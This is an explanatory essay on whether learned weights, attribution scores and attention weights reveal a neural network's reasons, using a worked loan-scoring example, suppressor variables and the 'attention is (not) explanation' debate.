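# Whether weights and attribution scores show a neural network's reasons

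## What it means to say that a network decided because of a feature

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of numbers into an output, such as a credit score or a diagnosis. The function may contain a handful of adjustable numbers or many billions, and a computer adjusts them step by step until the outputs fit a collection of past cases. People who are refused a loan by such a system usually want to know why. The common answer is "the network decided this because of that feature", and the common evidence is a large weight or a high attribution score. That answer can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may not support the others.

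### Units, weights and training

A feature is one input to the network. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a network that predicts whether patients in critical care will die. Age is one feature, and a pre-existing condition is another. Every feature has to be a number, so a condition might be recorded as 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not.

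The features go to the first layer of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant) and applies a simple function to the total to get its activation. Suppose a unit with weights 0.5 and −3 and no constant receives the numbers 4 and 1. The total is 2 − 3 = −1, and if the unit's function replaces negative totals with zero, as many do, the activation is 0. Activations pass to the next layer, which has its own weights, and the last layer produces the output. After training, the weights stay the same for every input, while the activations change with the input.

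Training sets the weights. In symbols, the network computes ŷ = f_θ(x), where x is the list of features, θ stands for all the weights together and ŷ is the output. The programmers start with arbitrary weights and a set of past cases for which they know the right answer y. They measure the error E, for instance the average of (ŷ − y)² over the cases. For each weight w the computer then works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

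w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small step size. If training goes well, the outputs are close to the right answers after many rounds. The error depends only on the outputs. A weight has its final value because that value helped bring the outputs closer to the answers, and the procedure gives it no other meaning.

### Lucie's mortgage

In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a customer called Lucie who applies for a mortgage on her bank's website. She enters her financial history and gives the bank access to her social media accounts, and the bank turns her down within minutes. A network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550, which counts as very poor, and no human took a direct part in the decision.

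The bank is willing to show Lucie everything. It starts with a diagram of SmartCredit, which has 10 layers of 128 units each. Every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, which makes 9 × 128 × 128 = 147,456 connections, each labeled with its weight. Lucie doesn't find this helpful. The bank then explains that the programmers used millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor, and that training adjusted the weights until SmartCredit's outputs came close to those scores. Finally, the bank shows Lucie her own input, a list of about 100,000 whole numbers, including her number of Twitter followers, and lets her follow the calculation through each layer to the output, 550.

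She points to a unit in the middle of the network and asks what the first number in its output, 13,483, has to do with her creditworthiness. The bank answers that the number means nothing by itself. She then asks an easier question, whether the result was due to her low income, her late credit card payments in her early twenties, or the fact that she follows some fans of French film on Twitter. The bank can show her where each of these appears in the list, but it can say little about how SmartCredit weighs them. It can only point again to the millions of operations between the list and the final output of 550.

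The bank extracted a chain of causes and displayed it, which Miller (2018) calls causal attribution in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that this is not necessarily an explanation, because most people cannot do anything with the chain. He also holds that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else, even if they don't state the alternative. Lucie may be asking why she got 550 rather than a score high enough for her to buy the house, or why she got 550 when her neighbour got 700, and these questions can have different answers.

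Attribution scores promise her something shorter than the chain. An attribution method gives each feature one number, meant to say how much that feature contributed to this one output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe such methods as ways of sharing out a difference. On one side stands the output for the actual input, f(x). On the other stands the output for a baseline, f(x′), where x′ is a reference input such as the average customer or a list of zeros. If the scores φ₁, φ₂ and so on satisfy completeness, they add up exactly to the gap:

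φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − f(x′)

With a baseline customer who scores 700, Lucie's 100,000 attribution scores would add up to −150, and she could look for the largest negative ones. The baseline partly serves as Miller's unspoken alternative, so a different baseline can give a different answer. Sarpong and Commey hold that every attribution method makes such assumptions. They also warn against confusing an attribution score with the effect of changing a feature, because the two match only under further conditions.

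### Four statements in one sentence

Suppose somebody runs such a method and tells Lucie that SmartCredit gave her 550 because of the French film fans. The sentence could mean any of these:

- The output would change if someone changed that feature and held the other inputs fixed. This is the influence claim.
- The feature carries information about the thing that the network predicts. This is the evidence claim.
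- The feature was the network's motivating reason: the network itself treated it as counting in favour of a low score.
- The feature was a normative reason: it really does count in favour of a low score.

The influence claim is only about the function. Lucie's bank could check it by changing one number in her list and running SmartCredit again, without knowing whether people like her repay their loans. Much practical advice relies on this kind of claim. Haufe and colleagues mention a bank that uses explanations to tell rejected customers what to change, such as their salary. They add that people who give such advice typically assume the change would alter the customer's real chance of default as well as the output.

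To test the evidence claim, the bank would need data about customers but would not need to run the network. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022) show in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* that a feature can influence a model's decision without having a statistical relation to the target. In their example, a substance in the body marks a disease, and its normal level differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A model that receives the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. Sex then influences the output, although sex alone does not help predict who is ill, and a clinician who hears that sex was "important" may wrongly take it for a risk factor. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, meaning that it has no relation to the target but the model uses it to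 cancel noise in another feature. Conversely, a network may give no weight to an informative feature because another feature already supplies the same information.

SmartCredit learned to match the scores of human assessors, so Lucie's taste in Twitter accounts might help predict the score an assessor would have given her without helping to predict whether she would repay the loan.

The remaining two claims use a distinction from philosophy. A normative reason favours an action, and a motivating reason is one for which somebody acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which may be both a good reason for it and her own reason. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which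 is her motivating reason but does not count in favour of the tax. A fact can also be evidence without being a normative reason. If following French film fans did predict default, people could still disagree about whether a bank ought to count it against anyone.

Philosophers dispute whether a network can have a motivating reason at all, but listeners tend to assume that it has one. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence that people understand machines by analogy with human behaviour. In one study it cites, both computer science students and laypeople read human-like thinking into an AI system from its explanations, even when those explanations contained no justification. An engineer who says "because of" and means only that a feature influenced the output may therefore lead Lucie to think that SmartCredit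 disapproves of French film.

The answer Lucie needs depends on why she is asking. Cappelen and Dever give her two motives: she wants to know what to change before she applies again, and she wants to be sure that the bank has not treated her capriciously. A true influence claim partly helps with the first. For the second, she needs to hear that there was a good ground for the refusal, and perhaps also that this ground led to the decision.

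### Four pairs of stockings

Some of the four claims can also be true of an ordinary human choice while others are false. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe posing as consumer researchers and asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nisbett and Wilson found this by accident while trying, without success, to influence shoppers through the smell of the garments.

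Position influenced the choices of the shoppers as a group, though nobody can tell which individuals would have chosen differently if the table had been turned round. The pairs did not differ in quality, so position was neither evidence of quality nor a normative reason to call one pair the best. Nobody gave position as a motivating reason when asked to explain the choice, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly whether it might have played a part. A shopper who said that the right-most pair had a finer knit would have given a motivating reason that was false.

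*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the conclusion many readers have drawn from the study, that people cannot be trusted about how they make decisions. It argues that this conclusion confuses a decision process with the psychological causes of that process. A shopper might describe her own deliberation correctly without knowing what biased it toward the item on the right. Of the four verdicts, only the one about motivating reasons depends on this dispute, because it relies on the shoppers' own reports.

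### A loan decision small enough to check

SmartCredit is far too large to check by hand, but a network with two features and a single unit is small enough to check and is sufficient to distinguish influence from evidence.

Imagine a bank that wants to predict whether customers will repay a loan. Two quantities describe each customer, both in thousands a month. One is true income, s. The other is d, the money that the customer moves into the current account from other accounts of his or her own. The two are independent, so knowing one is no help in guessing the other, and only s predicts repayment. The bank has no direct record of s. Its network receives two features:

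inflow = s + d  
transfers = d

Inflow is everything that arrives in the current account, and it mixes income with money that the customer already had. The network's single unit multiplies inflow by a weight w₁ and transfers by a weight w₂ and adds the products. That gives w₁(s + d) + w₂d, or w₁s + (w₁ + w₂)d. If training is to make the output equal to s for every customer, w₁ must be 1 and the two weights must cancel, so w₂ must be −1. The finished network computes

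score = inflow − transfers

and the bank approves a loan at a score of 2.5 or more.

| | True income s (not an input) | Transfers d | Inflow | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | refused |
| The average applicant | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | approved |

The structure of this example comes from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025), which uses the same two equations and weights to introduce suppressor variables. Transfers are the suppressor here. Haufe and colleagues discuss a similar example and remark that such cases call into question the notion of a model "basing its decision on" a feature.

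The sentence "the network refused her because of her transfers" is true as an influence claim, because lowering transfers from 3 to 2 while holding inflow at 5 raises the score to 3, which means approval. But if the applicant really moved one thousand less between her accounts, her inflow would also fall, to 4, and the score would stay at 4 − 2 = 2. The sentence is false as an evidence claim, because transfers alone carry no information about repayment. They are useful only alongside inflow, where they show how much of the inflow is not income. With the average applicant as the baseline, a complete set of attribution scores must add up to 2 − 3 = −1, however a method divides that total between the two features. This arithmetic doesn't establish whether the transfers were anybody's reason for refusing her, or whether they were a good one.

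Someone checking the sentence can start with the weights, 1 and −1, which are open to inspection. The next step is to look at attribution scores, which also depend on the applicant's numbers and the baseline. Before relying on these scores, the checker has to test their faithfulness, meaning how well they match what the network computes. The checker can then intervene by setting an input or an activation to a chosen value and observing the output. Once these steps have established what caused the refusal, the checker can ask whether that cause was also a reason.

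## Reading importance from the size of learned weights

The loan network's weights, 1 for inflow and −1 for transfers, show how much the score changes when one input changes and the other stays the same. For any customer, an extra one thousand a month of inflow raises the score by exactly 1, and an extra one thousand in transfers lowers it by exactly 1.

Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* that people usually think of linear models as interpretable because of this additive structure. To compare the weights of different features, analysts first standardise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies in the data. Each weight is then the change in the output when its feature increases by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. A large weight in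 such a model is therefore proof of a large influence. Most networks that people want explained do not meet these conditions, and even where they hold, the weight supports only a claim about influence.

### Units

Suppose the bank records inflow in single euros instead of thousands and trains the network again. The applicant's inflow changes from 5 to 5,000, and the weight on inflow changes from 1 to 0.001. Her score is still 0.001 × 5,000 − 1 × 3 = 2, so the bank still refuses her. But the weight on transfers is now a thousand times as large as the weight on inflow, only because the unit changed.

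The same thing happens with real data in *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial for the programming library scikit-learn. It fits a linear model to the logarithm of hourly wages, using a 1985 survey of 534 people. The largest raw weight, −0.117, is for not being in a union, while the weight for a year of experience is only 0.035. But union membership can only be 0 or 1, while experience ranges from 0 to 55 years. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation gives about 0.43 for experience and less than 0.05 for union membership.

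Standardising makes the weights comparable, but it also makes them depend on the population. If the bank's next customers vary twice as widely in their transfers, the standardised weight on transfers doubles, even though the network hasn't changed.

### Weights spread over several layers

In a network with more than one layer, the size of a single weight can be arbitrary even when all the features share a scale. This is because of how the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common kind of unit, behaves. It replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged, so multiplying the total by ten also multiplies the activation by ten.

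Suppose one such hidden unit sits between the loan features and the score, with incoming weights of 1 and −1 and an outgoing weight of 1. For the applicant, the total is 5 − 3 = 2, so the activation and the score are both 2. If we multiply the incoming weights by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10, the total becomes 50 − 30 = 20, the activation is 20, and the score is still 0.1 × 20 = 2. The average applicant still gets 3, and a customer with a negative total gets 0 from both versions. If the unit has a constant, that must be multiplied by 10 as well. The two networks give the same output for every input, yet one has first-layer weights ten times as large as the other's. Every hidden unit in a ReLU network can be rescaled this way separately, by any positive factor. If SmartCredit used ReLUs, its eight middle layers alone would have 8 × 128 = 1,024 such units.

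The product of the incoming and outgoing weights survives the change, since 10 × 0.1 = 1 × 1. Ecologists, who began using small neural networks in the 1990s to predict things like the presence of a species, relied on methods that combine the two. Write w_ih for the weight from feature i to hidden unit h, and v_h for the weight from that unit to the output. The connection weight method, which the ecologist Julian Olden championed, adds up the products along all the paths from a feature to the output:

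C_i = Σ_h w_ih · v_h

Garson's algorithm, published in 1991, ignores the signs and works with shares. In its usual form, it calculates what fraction of each hidden unit's total connection strength comes from feature i, and adds these fractions over the hidden units:

G_i = Σ_h ( |w_ih · v_h| / Σ_k |w_kh · v_h| )

Dividing each G_i by their total turns the results into percentages. The outgoing weight v_h cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A hidden unit that barely affects the output therefore counts as much as one that dominates it.

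The two methods can rank the same features in opposite orders. Another scoring network with the same two features and two hidden ReLUs could have weights of 1 from inflow to both units, weights of 2 and −2 from transfers, and outgoing weights of 1. Olden's method would give inflow a score of 1 + 1 = 2 and transfers a score of 2 − 2 = 0. Garson's would give transfers two thirds of the importance and inflow one third.

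Olden's zero is correct for the average applicant, who has an inflow of 4 and transfers of 1. The units' totals are 6 and 2, the output is 8, and a small rise in transfers raises one unit's total by exactly as much as it lowers the other's. The refused applicant has an inflow of 5 and transfers of 3, so the totals are 11 and −1. The second unit's activation is 0, so it doesn't offset changes in the first. If her transfers fall from 3 to 2.9, the output falls from 11 to 10.8. Transfers influence her output despite their combined weight of zero, because their influence depends on which units are active for her, which the formula leaves out.

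Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, tested such methods on simulated data with known numerical relationships, because an earlier comparison had used real ecological data, where nobody knew the true importance of the variables. They measured how closely each method's ranking matched the true one. Connection weights reached an average similarity of 0.92, while the other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. Garson's algorithm did worst, although ecologists used it most. This result seems to depend on the design of the simulations, because Garson's algorithm did better than connection weights in later simulations meant to correct that design. Another simulation study, *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, used a method that randomises the inputs rather than reading the weights.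 This method ranked the variables at least as well as connection weights did, and it needs no assumptions about the network's architecture.

### Correlated features

In scikit-learn's wage model, the weight on age is −0.031 per year, even though a plot of wages against age in the survey slopes upward. The weight measures only how the prediction changes if age rises while experience, education and everything else stay fixed.

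When the scikit-learn tutorial refits the model 25 times on different parts of the data, the weights on age and experience vary widely, and whenever one is positive, the other is negative. In the rows that the tutorial prints, experience is exactly age minus years of education minus 6, and the averages over all 534 people fit the same rule almost exactly. For people who follow the rule, adding any number c to the weights on experience and education, subtracting c from the weight on age, and adding 6c to the constant leaves the predictions unchanged. The data therefore provide almost no basis for choosing between these versions of the model. When the tutorial drops age from the model, the weight on experience varies much less.

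Sharma and colleagues describe the general mechanism. Two standardised features with a correlation of 0.99 nearly always rise and fall together. Their correlation matrix has an eigenvalue of 1.99 for the direction in which they move together and 0.01 for the direction in which they move apart. The uncertainty in the weights along each direction is proportional to 1 divided by the eigenvalue, so it is about 200 times as large for the second. Training therefore determines the sum of the two weights much more precisely than their difference, and weights of 5.5 and −4.5 may fit nearly as well as 0.5 and 0.5.

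They propose two conditions for giving weights a physical meaning. The weights should stay about the same from one sample of data to the next, and similar features should have similar weights. In their main examples, the weights meet neither condition. One example is a set of 21,263 superconducting materials, which Sharma and colleagues describe with 81 features, including ten closely related summaries (mean, weighted mean and so on) for each of eight properties of the chemical elements. Neighbouring summaries can get large weights with opposite signs. Ridge regression, a common remedy, adds a penalty for large weights to the training error. This reduces the fluctuations, but the pattern of weights can still change considerably with the strength of the penalty while the accuracy of the predictions hardly changes. Correlation between features also makes rankings based on attribution scores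 unstable.

### A large weight on an uninformative feature

The weight on transfers in the loan network has none of these defects. Both features are in thousands, the network has a single layer, and the weight will be −1 however often the bank retrains on new customers. But although this weight is as large in magnitude as the weight on inflow, transfers are unrelated to repayment.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, brought this problem to the attention of brain researchers. These researchers often train a linear classifier to tell from brain recordings which task a person is doing, then map its weights to show where in the brain the task takes place. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who uses such a map to decide where to cut. She might remove tissue unrelated to the function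 in question and miss the tissue involved in it.

Their first example has the same structure as the loan network. One sensor records the brain signal plus the heartbeat, a second records only the heartbeat, and the best classifier subtracts the second from the first. They write that two nonzero weights show only that at least one sensor contains the signal.

In their second example, the uninformative feature gets the larger weight. The two classes have averages of 1.5 and −1.5 on the first feature and the same average on the second. Within each class, the features have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The first feature alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second has 0.04. The best linear combination has a correlation of 0.92, but it gives the second feature twice the weight of the first, so ranking the features by weight would put the uninformative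 one first.

Haufe and colleagues explain this by noting that a set of weights must both pick up the signal and suppress the noise. Nobody can tell from a single weight how much of it serves each purpose. The sign doesn't reliably show the direction of a relationship either, so the weight of −1 does not mean that customers with high transfers repay less often.

### From weights to activation patterns

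Their remedy is to turn the question around. The weights describe how to get from the features to the score. To find out which features contain the thing that the score measures, one needs a model that goes from the score to the features:

x = a · ŝ + ε

Here x is the list of features, ŝ is the network's output, and ε is the part of the features uncorrelated with the output. Each entry of the list a is how much the corresponding feature rises, on average, when the output rises by 1. Haufe and colleagues call this list an activation pattern, a term from brain research that has nothing to do with the activations of a network's units.

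Three steps lead from the weights w to the pattern. Measure everything as a deviation from its average, multiply both sides of the equation by ŝ, and take the average over all cases. The left side becomes the covariance of the features with the output. On the right, the term with ε disappears, which leaves a times the variance of the output. Since the output is itself the weighted sum of the features, its covariance with them is Σₓw, where Σₓ is the table of the features' variances and covariances. So

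a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ)

In the loan example, write σ_s² for the variance of true income and σ_d² for the variance of transfers. Income and transfers are independent, so inflow has the variance σ_s² + σ_d², and its covariance with transfers is σ_d². Multiplying by the weights 1 and −1 gives

inflow: (σ_s² + σ_d²) × 1 + σ_d² × (−1) = σ_s²  
transfers: σ_d² × 1 + σ_d² × (−1) = 0

The score equals true income, so its variance is σ_s², and dividing by this gives the pattern (1, 0). Customers whose score is one point higher have, on average, one thousand more in inflow and the same amount in transfers. In the second example from the brain paper, where the weights are 1 and 2, the same calculation gives zero for the useless feature: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.

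If the features are standardised and uncorrelated, the pattern is proportional to the weights, so one can read the weights directly. Haufe and colleagues say that real brain data hardly ever meet this condition, and the features in a credit file are unlikely to meet it either. Brain researchers still use the correction. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, from 2026, applies it because models often put weight on places with no relevant signal, where the weights only cancel noise.

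The correction needs a good estimate of the covariances, which small samples with many features do not provide, as Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*. The pattern is also only a check on the evidence claim, and the weights remain the correct account of the network's calculation. A bank that used the pattern to describe its network would think that the score equals inflow, which would give the applicant 5 points and a loan. For a linear model fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the target, which one can calculate from the data without any model.

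### How often suppressors mislead

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, question whether suppressors make weight maps useless. They object that the examples of Haufe and colleagues have unusually weak signals. They took five minutes of recordings from electrodes in the brain of a resting epilepsy patient and divided them into trials of two invented conditions, A and B. They added an artificial signal to the A trials, on between 2 and all 38 of the usable electrodes and at 1 to 8 times the strength of the noise. They then trained two kinds of linear classifier and checked whether electrodes without the added signal received high weights.

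When the signal was weak, some electrodes without signal received high weights. These false positives disappeared when the signal was strong, and in most conditions an electrode without signal was unlikely to be among the ten with the highest weights. Testing each electrode separately was an imperfect alternative because it gave false positives when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can sometimes be trusted as a proxy for the signal, but concede that it is hard to know whether this is true for a real data set.

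The loan example fits both sides of this exchange. Suppose that true income has a standard deviation of 1, and compute the standardised weights for customers whose transfers vary a lot and for customers whose transfers vary little:

| | Inflow | Transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weight | 1 | −1 |
| Standardised weight, transfers vary three times as much as income | 3.16 | −3 |
| Standardised weight, transfers vary a tenth as much as income | 1.00 | −0.10 |
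| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

The suppressor's standardised weight is small when there is little noise to cancel, so ranking features by standardised weight gives the correct order. With a lot of noise, the suppressor looks nearly as important as the informative feature. The learned weights are the same in both cases, so the bank cannot use them to tell which row applies to it.

### Do attribution methods do better?

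Attribution scores were supposed to improve on raw weights, so Wilming and colleagues built a benchmark in 2022 to test whether they assign importance to suppressors. They generated 8 × 8 pixel images in two classes. The class affects a patch in the upper left corner and another in the lower left. A distractor, unrelated to the class, affects the upper left and the upper right. A classifier can use the upper right corner to subtract the distractor from the upper left, so the upper right pixels are suppressors, and any importance assigned to them is a false positive. The team made 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, trained linear classifiers and a single-layer neural network, and applied more than a dozen attribution methods.

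They scored each method by how well it separated the pixels related to the class from the others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a simple linear model around one input, levelled off at about 0.6 even when the classifiers were almost always right. So did methods that shuffle one feature's values and measure the loss of accuracy. Some methods gave more importance to the upper right corner, which has no information about the class, than to the lower left corner, which has only information about the class. The activation pattern and related methods came close to 1.

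However, two of the best methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, produced almost the same map for a single image as for the whole data set, and the map barely resembled the image it was meant to explain. They had found the pixels that matter in general, which is what the benchmark measures. A customer who asks why she was refused needs to know what mattered in her own case.

A benchmark can only show what happens on the data that somebody generated. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, therefore worked out the scores algebraically for a problem with two features. The first contains the class plus noise. The second contains only noise, and the two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation c. The best classifier has weights in the proportion

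w₂ / w₁ = −c · s₁ / s₂

The useless feature gets a nonzero weight unless the correlation c is zero. In one of the paper's illustrations, the correlation is 0.8 and the variances are 0.8 and 0.5, which makes the two weights almost equal in size.

Most of the methods in the paper give the suppressor a nonzero score because of this weight. For a linear model, the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature, is the weight itself, and LIME gives a score proportional to it. Integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP, two popular attribution methods, also give the suppressor a nonzero score. So does the search for the smallest change of input that would reverse the decision, because that change includes a change to the suppressor. The activation pattern and a few other methods, all of which use the correlations in the training data, give it a score of exactly zero. Using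 these correlations doesn't guarantee a score of zero, since a version of SHAP that takes them into account gives the suppressor a score that depends partly on the value of the other feature.

The derivations cover a linear problem with a perfect suppressor. Wilming and colleagues admit that if the second feature contained a little information about the class, its correct importance would be unclear.

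### Whether the network uses transfers

In their 2026 paper, Haufe and colleagues use these results to argue that the whole field should change how it develops explanation methods. They say a method has the "statistical association property" if every feature it gives a nonzero score is statistically related to the target. Weights and most popular methods lack this property. They argue that every common use of explanations relies on it, whether people want to check a model, make a scientific discovery or find something to change. At present, they say, developers start with an algorithm, which in effect defines the problem it solves. They recommend that developers instead first ask what users need to know and state it as a formal problem, then design a method and test it on data with known answers.

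The loan network does use transfers, since lowering them while inflow stays at 5 turns the refusal into an approval. A method that gave transfers a score of zero would hide this. The 2022 benchmark paper itself counts every feature with a nonzero weight in a linear model as influential. The weight of −1 therefore correctly shows that transfers influence the decision, and it is a false positive only when someone takes it to show that transfers are evidence.

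The 2026 paper also gives a case where someone needs to know a feature's influence. A developer who wants to remove unused features from a model has to find all the features the model uses, including suppressors. If the bank deleted transfers because their activation pattern is zero, it would begin lending to people based on money they had moved between their own accounts. The association property is therefore a reasonable requirement when a doctor or a loan officer will take "important" to mean "informative", but not for every purpose.

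A regulator may not be able to tell from a model's weights how it uses a protected attribute such as sex. Haufe and colleagues consider a hiring model with a nonzero weight on such an attribute. The model may be using a relation between sex and job performance, or it may be subtracting an effect of sex from another feature so that the final score no longer depends on sex. The weight could be the same in both cases, and a rule forbidding any nonzero weight would make the second model less fair. To distinguish the two, the regulator has to know how the features are related in the data and, if possible, what causes what.

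Even as a statement about influence, the weight of −1 applies equally to the refused applicant and to the average applicant, who was approved.

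## Reading importance from attention weights

An attention weight, like the weights in the loan network, is a number that multiplies a signal. But the network computes it anew for each input, so it could in principle explain one customer's refusal. Most networks that process text use attention weights, including large language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. A lender that used such a network to read customers' letters could color each word by its attention weight and present the result as a map of which words mattered.

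### Queries, keys and values

The network splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a vector, meaning a list of numbers. A part of the network called an attention head multiplies each vector by three tables of learned weights. This gives every position three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the head takes that position's query q and goes through three steps:

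1. It compares q with the key k_j of each position j, by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. It divides the result by √d, where d is the length of the list.
2. It turns these match scores into attention weights with a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.
3. It multiplies each position's value vector v_j by its attention weight and adds up the results.

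In symbols, following *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025),

α_j = exp(q·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q·k_m / √d)  
output = Σ_j α_j v_j

The weights α_j are never negative and add up to 1, so they look like percentages of importance. Reading them also takes no extra computation, because the network has to compute them anyway. But Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) point out in *Why Attention is Not Explanation* that the researchers who introduced attention wanted more accurate models and did not claim that people could interpret the weights.

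### A large weight that adds almost nothing

Suppose the lender's network reads the note "the income fell", and one head computes match scores of 2.08, 0 and 0 for the three words. Raising e to these powers gives about 8, 1 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Let the value vectors have two numbers each:

| Word | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
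| the | 0.8 | (0.01, 0) | (0.008, 0) |
| income | 0.1 | (2, 1) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| fell | 0.1 | (1, −4) | (0.1, −0.4) |
| Output | | | (0.308, −0.3) |

"The" receives 80% of the attention but adds only 0.008 to one of the two output numbers. Because of mismatches like this, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the size of the weighted vector instead of the weight. In this example, the sizes are 0.008 for "the", 0.22 for "income" and 0.41 for "fell", so the word with the largest weight ranks last. A small weight can also add more than a large one. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of size 20 adds twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of size 1.

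The word "the" still made a difference. If the lender deletes it, softmax divides all the attention between the other two words, which now get 0.5 each. The output becomes (1.5, −1.5), about five times as large as before. "The" contributed almost nothing to the sum, but it kept the other contributions small. Whether it counts as influencing the output depends on whether one tests this by setting its value vector to zero or by removing the word.

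### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights show which words are responsible for an output. Their tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, detecting diabetes in hospital discharge notes, answering questions about a text and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They mainly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information from one word to the next. Their networks read each text in both directions, and a single attention layer then combined the resulting vectors.

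In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with the gradient for each word and with the change in the output after deleting the word. They measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across the data sets, attention's average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with deletion. For a much simpler network that processed each word separately, the agreement with gradients ranged from 0.48 to 0.84.

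The contrast suggests that the trouble comes from recurrent networks mixing information across words. The vector at the position of "waste" may contain information from the whole review, so a large weight on that position isn't necessarily a large weight on that word.

Jain and Wallace also reasoned that different attention weights should lead to different predictions. They kept the vectors fixed, shuffled the attention weights 100 times and recomputed the output. For one negative film review, the network gave the word "waste" a large weight and output 0.01, where 0 means negative and 1 means positive. Shuffling the weights changed this output by a median of only 0.006.

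Jain and Wallace then searched for the attention weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For the same review, they found weights that emphasized "was" instead of "waste", and the output was still 0.01. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. In many cases, the divergence was close to that maximum. The main exception was notes that the network classified as showing diabetes, where changing the weights did change the output. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these notes are nearly decisive.

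"Attention is not Explanation" concedes that gradients and deletion don't give the true importance of words either, and that ranking many irrelevant words may lower the correlations between these measures and attention weights. It also concedes that the network itself might be very unlikely to produce the alternative attention weights reported in the paper.

### The reply

This last concession is central to *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019). Wiegreffe and Pinter find the correlation results convincing but object to the search for alternative weights. Training adjusts the attention layer together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace broke that connection by choosing new weights separately for every text. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, which the network reduces to a single score. With so many weights to adjust and one number to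 match, it is not surprising that a search succeeds. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention may provide *an* explanation even if it isn't the only one.

They ran four tests on the classification tasks.

**Equal weights.** The researchers forced the network to give every word the same attention. On two news data sets, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, fell by less than 0.01, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped these data sets because attention can hardly explain predictions that the network makes almost as well without it. On the diabetes data set, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

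Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the network eight times from different random initial weights to see how much this alone changed the attention weights. The attention weights stayed surprisingly similar on short film-review sentences but varied a lot on medical notes of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes less impressive.

A second network, the adversary, was trained to imitate the first network's predictions while moving its attention weights as far from the first's as possible. Unlike the original search, it had to use one set of learned parameters for all texts. It partly succeeded. On full-length film reviews, it reached an F1 score of 0.906 with an average attention divergence of 0.405, but its predictions drifted more as its attention weights moved further away.

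**Attention as a guide.** They gave attention weights from various sources to a simple network that looks at each word without its neighbors, and trained this network to classify the texts. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
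| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

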